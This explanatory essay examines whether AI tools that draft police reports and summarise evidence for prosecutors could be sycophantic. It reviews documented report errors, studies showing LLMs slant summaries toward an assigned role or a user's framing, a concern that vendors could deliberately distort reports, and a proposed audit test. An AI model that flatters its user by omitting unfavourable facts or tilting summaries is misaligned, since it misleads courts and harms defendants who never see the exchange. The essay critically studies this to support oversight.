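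Burn-Murdoch's argument about opinions is weakest where he infers from chatbots' moderate replies that they make people more moderate. His chatbots may well have given the answers he recorded, and they could have flattered users at the same time. But the views of real people who discussed policy with similar chatbots did not move closer together, and occasional remarks in ordinary use barely changed people's views. The fear that today's chatbots are radicalising their users has the same problem. Only chatbots instructed to be sycophantic made people more extreme in Rathje and colleagues' experiments, and the Reddit study measured what people posted, which may differ from what they believe.

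Hostility needs a separate explanation. It fell in Kim and colleagues' experiment, where opinions did not change, and on a forum where the two sides moved further apart. Hostility may depend more on who seems to be speaking, and how politely, than on whether the chatbot agrees. In the one experiment that checked, most of the improvement disappeared within a month. For the effect to last, a chatbot would probably have to keep providing such conversations, and people would have to keep wanting them.

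## Could sycophancy distort AI tools used by police and prosecutors?

An AI tool that wrongly takes a police officer's side could harm a suspect who never saw the exchange, whereas a user whose chatbot does the same in a family quarrel lives with the result. Jake Laperruque raised this danger in Tech Policy Press on 5 August 2026. He is a fellow at the publication and deputy director of the Security and Surveillance Project at the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group.

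The article is an advocate's warning, and much of it consists of "what if" questions. It gives no example of sycophancy in a police tool, and there seems to be no published test for it. Researchers have found many errors in these tools, but errors alone don't show that a tool is sycophantic.

Thompson shares Laperruque's worry, and warned readers of Criminal Legal News in *Police AI and “Sycophancy”* that new evidence tools might give police the answers they want.

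### What the tools do

Axon, the maker of the Taser and a leading supplier of body cameras, sells a program named Draft One. It transcribes the audio from an officer's camera, and an LLM turns the transcript into a first draft of the police report. The officer then has to correct the draft and sign it.

Truleo markets its software as a virtual detective that reads case files, writes summaries and timelines, and suggests leads. Thomson Reuters offers prosecutors a version of its legal assistant CoCounsel, which Laperruque says can summarise evidence, pick out key facts and draft charging documents and plea agreements.

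Police forces are adopting tools like these quickly. City Journal's *Police Tech’s PR Problem* (2026) describes a meeting of leaders from 13 American police agencies. About four fifths of the agencies had deployed at least one AI tool, and two fifths had provided no AI-specific training. Officers in several New Jersey towns use AI to draft incident reports, and police in Cape May County have used it to look for clues in the decades-old disappearance of an 11-year-old boy, according to News From The States' *As police increasingly embrace AI, some wait for regulations and proof* (2026).

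### How a tool could take the user's side

Laperruque extends the Stanford team's argument about incentives to police work, where a preference for agreeable tools could make them even more agreeable. This could affect a criminal case at three stages.

The first is the police report. American officers may briefly stop someone (a "Terry stop") if they reasonably suspect a crime, and they may use force only if it is reasonable in the circumstances. Both judgments often depend on small details. Suppose a driver reached towards his pocket just before an officer drew a gun. A draft could mention the reach but omit that the officer had just asked for his licence. Every sentence would be true, but the omission would make the officer look much more justified.

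At the second stage, an investigator has a suspect and asks an AI tool to summarize the case. A sycophantic tool might lead with the evidence against the suspect and leave out a witness who supports their alibi. The investigator might then take the summary as independent confirmation, even though it reflects their own suspicion.

Vagle argues in *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability* that people tend to treat software as an unbiased observer. He describes how police arrested Angela Lipps in Tennessee in July 2025 after facial recognition software linked her to bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited. She spent more than five months in jail. The error was a false match, not sycophancy, but the case shows how much damage an unchecked answer can do.

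The third stage is disclosure. Under the Supreme Court's 1963 decision in Brady v. Maryland, prosecutors must give the defence any evidence in the state's hands that favours the accused and could matter to the verdict or the sentence. The duty applies even if they overlook the evidence in good faith. Laperruque fears that an AI assistant shaped to please prosecutors would define this category too narrowly. Defendants can hardly challenge the withholding of a document they do not know about, so such errors could stay hidden for years.

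The three tools leave different amounts of room for sycophancy. To be sycophantic, a model needs some cue about what its user wants, and Draft One mostly gets a recording. But the recording includes whatever the officer says. An officer who shouts "stop resisting" puts a claim about the suspect into the transcript, and the software can't check visually whether it is true. Anchorage's deputy police chief told the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, that the software also misses anything an officer sees but doesn't say aloud.

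Truleo and CoCounsel seem more exposed to sycophancy because users can ask them questions, and a question can reveal the answer the user hopes for. Truleo's suggested prompt, "scan the case - what am I missing?", is fairly good because it invites disagreement, unlike a prompt such as "Show me how Smith did it".

It is also unclear whether police tools learn from officers' reactions, as Laperruque's feedback loop requires. Even if they don't, the tools could inherit sycophancy from the general-purpose models that many vendors build on.

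### Errors that people have found

The best-known and least dangerous error occurred in Heber City, Utah, where an AI-written report stated that an officer had turned into a frog, because the body camera had picked up the film *The Princess and the Frog* playing in the background. Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* also quotes emails that Forbes obtained from police in Lafayette, Indiana. Officers there complained that another Axon product, Form One, got names and number plates wrong even when people stated them clearly on camera. Axon replied that Lafayette had early access to the tool.

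Less obvious mistakes are more worrying. *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, describes a 2025 Carnegie Mellon University project that produced police reports with three kinds of generative AI. In one assault case, the researchers wrote in their notes that nobody had taken the victim to a medical facility, but gave no reason. In the AI-generated report, the victim had refused to go.

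In Britain, a system being tested for writing witness statements added that a woman was "of average height and brown hair", although nobody had described her in the interview. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (2026), which reports the example, warns that additions and omissions could make a case look stronger or weaker than it is.

The invented refusal makes the emergency response look better, which could be flattery, but a model that fills gaps with the most common explanation would make the same mistake. Some errors also hurt the officer who files the report. Prosecutors in King County, Washington, complained about a report that mentioned an officer who wasn't at the scene, a mistake that defence lawyers could use to attack the reporting officer's testimony for years. To show sycophancy, researchers would have to sort a large number of errors by whom they favour, and no one appears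 to have done this.

A court case in Chicago comes closest to a real example. According to Techdirt's *ChatGPT Is Pitching In To Help Federal Officers Misrepresent Confrontations With Protesters*, Judge Sara Ellis saw body-camera footage of an immigration agent giving ChatGPT a brief description and several images and asking it to write a report on the use of force. Ellis found discrepancies between official accounts and the footage, and wrote that the use of ChatGPT "may explain the inaccuracy of these reports". But the agent's description could already have been slanted. Determining whether the agent or ChatGPT introduced the inaccuracies would require comparing the description with ChatGPT's report.

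### Do supervisors notice?

Adams et al. asked 92 experienced police supervisors to rate 80 reports without telling them which ones involved AI. Officers had used the AI tool Draft One for 20 of the reports, according to the American Civil Liberties Union. The supervisors were no better than a coin flip at identifying those reports. They rated the AI-assisted reports lower for accuracy, enough to move a typical report from the 50th to about the 36th percentile, but approved both kinds at the same rate, about 22%.

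The accuracy result is only suggestive. Its p-value was 0.038, but the researchers examined six dimensions of quality, and a standard correction for six comparisons would require a value below about 0.008. All six estimates were worse for AI. That would happen by chance about 3% of the time if the estimates were independent, but ratings by the same supervisors tend to rise and fall together. The ratings also measure how accurate a report seems to a reader, not how well it matches the footage.

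In *From Weapons to Events*, Mustafa and Husain (2026) compared the output of AI systems that analyse both video and sound with 27 public recordings from British police cameras, 118 minutes in all. Even the system that did best overall reported events the recording didn't support in 13.6% of cases and attributed 27.7% of utterances to the wrong kind of speaker, such as a member of the public instead of an officer. It matters a great deal in court who said "I'm going to hit you". But the recordings overrepresent severe and widely publicised incidents, and police haven't used this system, so the rates don't apply to Draft One.

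### What happens when a model knows whose side it is on?

The most relevant experiment used court judgments instead of police evidence. In *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025) had two LLMs, OpenAI's o1 and Meta's Llama 3.3, summarise 200 Swiss Supreme Court decisions, half of them criminal. For each criminal case, each model wrote one summary as a judge, one as a prosecutor, one as a defence lawyer and one with no assigned role.

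Other models then listed the facts and legal arguments in each judgment, labelled them as good or bad for the defence, and checked which ones appeared in the summaries. The researchers calculated a balance for each role:

$$\text{balance} = \text{share of favourable points included} - \text{share of unfavourable points included}$$

The table gives the balance in percentage points for the criminal cases. A higher number is better for the defence, and each range shows the results from two judge models.

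| Assigned role | Facts | Court's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7 to 4.8 | −6.1 to −4.4 |
| Judge | 2.6 to 3.0 | −9.7 to −7.1 |
| Prosecutor | 0.1 to 1.9 | −10.5 to −9.3 |
| Defence lawyer | 1.2 to 4.1 | −3.6 to −2.5 |

The choice between prosecutor and defence lawyer changed the balance of facts by only one or two points, a small difference compared with the variation between versions of the test. Summaries with no assigned role were more favourable to the defence on facts than those written for a defence lawyer. The effect on legal reasoning was larger, about seven points, and in the expected direction.

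Some of this is obedience rather than sycophancy, because the researchers told the "defence lawyer" to argue for a client. The prosecutor result is stronger evidence of sycophancy. Swiss prosecutors have a duty to consider evidence on both sides, and the instructions repeated it, but the prosecutor summaries still included less of the reasoning that helped the defence than the neutral summaries did. Cho and colleagues warn that a model could also infer its user's role from earlier conversations. No such inference would be needed in a tool sold specifically to prosecutors.

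A judgment is much tidier than a case file, though, because a court has already settled the facts. A model's summary of 2,000 pages of contradictory statements leaves more room for selection, so the effect on facts could be larger.

Other experiments show models accepting a user's framing. *DLawBench* (2026), a test based on legal consultations, found that models can adopt a client's unverified version of events and then construct legal arguments for it. The arguments look professional, which makes the error harder to spot. In *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026), six models generally agreed more with a position when the wording favoured it. The effect was stronger for judgments of preference than for moral verdicts, possibly because preferences are more ambiguous. If so, other ambiguous questions, such as whether an officer's force was reasonable, could be vulnerable too.

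Better models may not solve the problem. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) tested whether LLMs resist misleading material that looks authoritative. As the amount of misleading material increased, accuracy on legal questions fell from 35.7% to 14.8%, and larger models tended to resist it less than smaller ones. The models were deferring to documents rather than to a user, but many of the official documents in a police file are written by the police.

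### Could vendors slant reports on purpose?

In *Another Problem With AI-Assisted Police Reports*, written for the ACLU, Stanley (2026) worries that a vendor could deliberately distort reports in its own favour. Axon sells Tasers, drones, cameras and number-plate readers as well as the report-writing software Draft One, so the software may describe incidents in which Axon's other products played a part. This concern differs from sycophancy, which favours the user and can develop without anyone intending it.

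Stanley's one good precedent is a training slideshow in which Vigilant Solutions, a maker of number-plate readers, recommended that police leave the technology out of their reports if they could. Motorola Solutions bought Vigilant in 2019 and now also sells an AI report writer. Stanley compares the risk of slanted reports to Volkswagen's use of hidden code to cheat on emissions tests, but doubts that any company is doing this yet.

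Distortion that favors the officer and distortion that favors Axon would sometimes look the same. A report that makes a Taser shot seem necessary would please both. But if the Taser failed and the officer had to draw a gun, their interests would differ, because the officer would want the failure in the report. To find out whom a slant serves, investigators could look at such cases or run the same recording through Axon's software and a rival's.

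### How vendors and police respond

Companies market AI report-writing tools to police mainly as a way to save time. Axon says on its website that Draft One halves the time it takes to write a report, according to Daily Press' *Police departments weigh using AI to write drafts of officers’ reports* (2026). Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, has said it could free up 25% of an officer's time, and FAS reports that Axon and Truleo have claimed time savings of 80% to 90% on reports.

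Halving the time spent on reports would free up 25% of an officer's day only if reports took up half of it. In a survey that FAS cites, 14% of officers spent more than four hours a day on reports, which is half of an eight-hour shift. A bigger saving per report would make the 25% easier to reach, but the best evidence shows no saving. *No Man's Hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024), a randomised trial of Draft One with police in Manchester, New Hampshire, found that officers finished their reports no faster and spent the time correcting the AI's drafts instead.

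Most of the Manchester officers still believed that the software had sped them up. That should make departments cautious about testimonials, such as a Heber City sergeant's report of saving six to eight hours a week. The officers' belief also gives some support to Laperruque's concern that users can favour a tool for reasons other than how well it works. But the Manchester department stopped using Draft One in 2024, and so did Anchorage, so departments don't always follow their officers' impressions.

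Police forces respond to concerns about accuracy by saying that a human remains in charge. A spokesman for police in Aurora, Colorado, told Westword that officers can't submit an AI draft directly and typically paste it into a Word document to revise it. Smith told Fortune (2024) that prosecutors never want to hear an officer testify that the AI wrote the report.

This safeguard depends on officers noticing mistakes. When the Carnegie Mellon researchers gave experienced officers reports with planted errors, the officers missed many of them, including a false statement that a suspect was holding a knife. They might do better at work, since this was an exercise and they had no training in editing AI text. But errors in a flattering draft would be even harder to catch, because officers have less reason to question a sentence that makes them look good.

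### Would the new laws reveal a slant?

At a minimum, Laperruque wants any AI tool that police use to be independently tested and continually checked. He says nobody independently tests Draft One. That overlooks the research on its speed and quality, but nobody seems to have independently tested it for sycophancy. He also objects that Draft One doesn't track which parts of a report an officer has edited. EFF found Axon's audit logs of little help in determining this. Axon has replied that nobody expects officers to save every draft they type in a word processor. EFF answers that a word-processor draft comes from one party, while an AI-assisted report comes from both Axon and the officer. It says the version Axon sent and the version the officer edited should arguably count as two records.

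California's law on AI-written police reports, SB 524, took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 524*, each report must name the AI program and state that AI wrote all or part of it, and an officer must sign to confirm that the facts are correct. For as long as the agency keeps the report, it must also keep the AI's first draft and a record of who used the program and which footage it drew on.

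Utah required a disclaimer on AI-assisted reports before California did, under a law that took effect in May 2025, although Police1's *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing* calls California the first state to require officers to disclose AI use publicly. The Utah law also requires authors to certify that they have checked a report for accuracy, and agencies to have a policy on AI. It doesn't require agencies to keep the first draft. The Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026) would have made agencies publish which safety settings they use, such as one that inserts obvious errors to check that officers are reading. The state Senate passed the bill 28–0, but it doesn't appear to have passed the House.

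| | California | Utah |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that AI helped write the report | yes | yes |
| Officer confirms the report's accuracy | yes | yes |
| Agency keeps the AI's first draft | yes | no |
| Agency records which footage the AI used | yes | no |

The AI first drafts kept under California's law will help reveal sycophancy only if someone compares them with the footage. Comparing them with the final reports shows only what officers changed, and officers may see no reason to change a draft that flatters them. The law doesn't require agencies to record which version of a model wrote the draft or what hidden instructions it had. It applies only to AI that drafts police reports from recordings or an officer's dictation, so it would not cover a case summary from Truleo or a disclosure review by CoCounsel.

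Wooten (2026), in *NY lawmakers consider new rules for police use of artificial intelligence*, reported on 30 November that New York legislators were considering how much oversight police AI needs. FAS wants the US Justice Department to test each product and publish the results, because most of the country's 18,000 police agencies are too small to do the testing themselves.

Laperruque suggests that it may be best to pause buying and using these tools. In Police Professional's *AI-powered policing is endangering public trust* (2026), two Canadian academics go further and call for a ban on police use of AI in Canada. City Journal disagrees, arguing that police technology brings large benefits and needs strong safeguards to keep the public's trust. The evidence on sycophancy is too limited to justify a ban by itself. But if report-writing tools don't save time, police would lose little by pausing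 them. The argument for a pause is weaker for tools that summarize cases, because they might find leads that detectives don't have time to look for.

### A test that could settle it

A direct test would give a tool the same footage with different accounts from the officer. It could work like this:

1. **Stage the incidents.** Actors play out stops and arrests in front of a body camera, so the testers know exactly what happened.
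2. **List the facts.** Independent reviewers pick ten facts that help the officer and ten that hurt, such as an unnecessary shove.
3. **Vary the account.** In one version, the officer says the suspect attacked first. In another, the officer admits to having possibly overreacted. A third has no account. For Draft One, which works from audio, the actor would record these remarks at the end of the footage.
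4. **Generate several drafts of each.** An LLM's output varies by chance, so one draft isn't enough.
5. **Check the drafts.** Reviewers who don't know which account the tool received mark which facts each draft includes and which claims the footage doesn't support.

The testers could then use the same balance as Cho and colleagues. All the numbers here are invented.

| Officer's account | Helpful facts included | Harmful facts included | Balance |
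|---|---|---|---|
| "He attacked me" | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 | +40 points |
| None | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 | +10 points |
| "I may have overreacted" | 7 of 10 | 8 of 10 | −10 points |

The 50-point gap between the first and last rows would be strong evidence of sycophancy, because only the officer's account changed. The 10-point lean without any account would be a separate problem, a general bias in favour of police. Reviewers would also need to distinguish "the officer said the man attacked him", which fairly records his account, from "the man attacked the officer", which presents it as fact.

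For prosecutors' tools, testers could plant documents that help the defence among others in a mock case file, then ask the tool what the prosecutor must disclose. Half the requests would be neutral, and half would come from a prosecutor who says the defendant is obviously guilty. If the prosecutor's confidence raised the share of missed documents from 5% to 10%, testers would need roughly 435 planted documents in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

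In a final stage, real officers and prosecutors should edit the output before reviewers score it again. This would test whether human editing removes the slant. If the officers and prosecutors remove only the errors that make them look bad, the edited report could be more one-sided than the draft.
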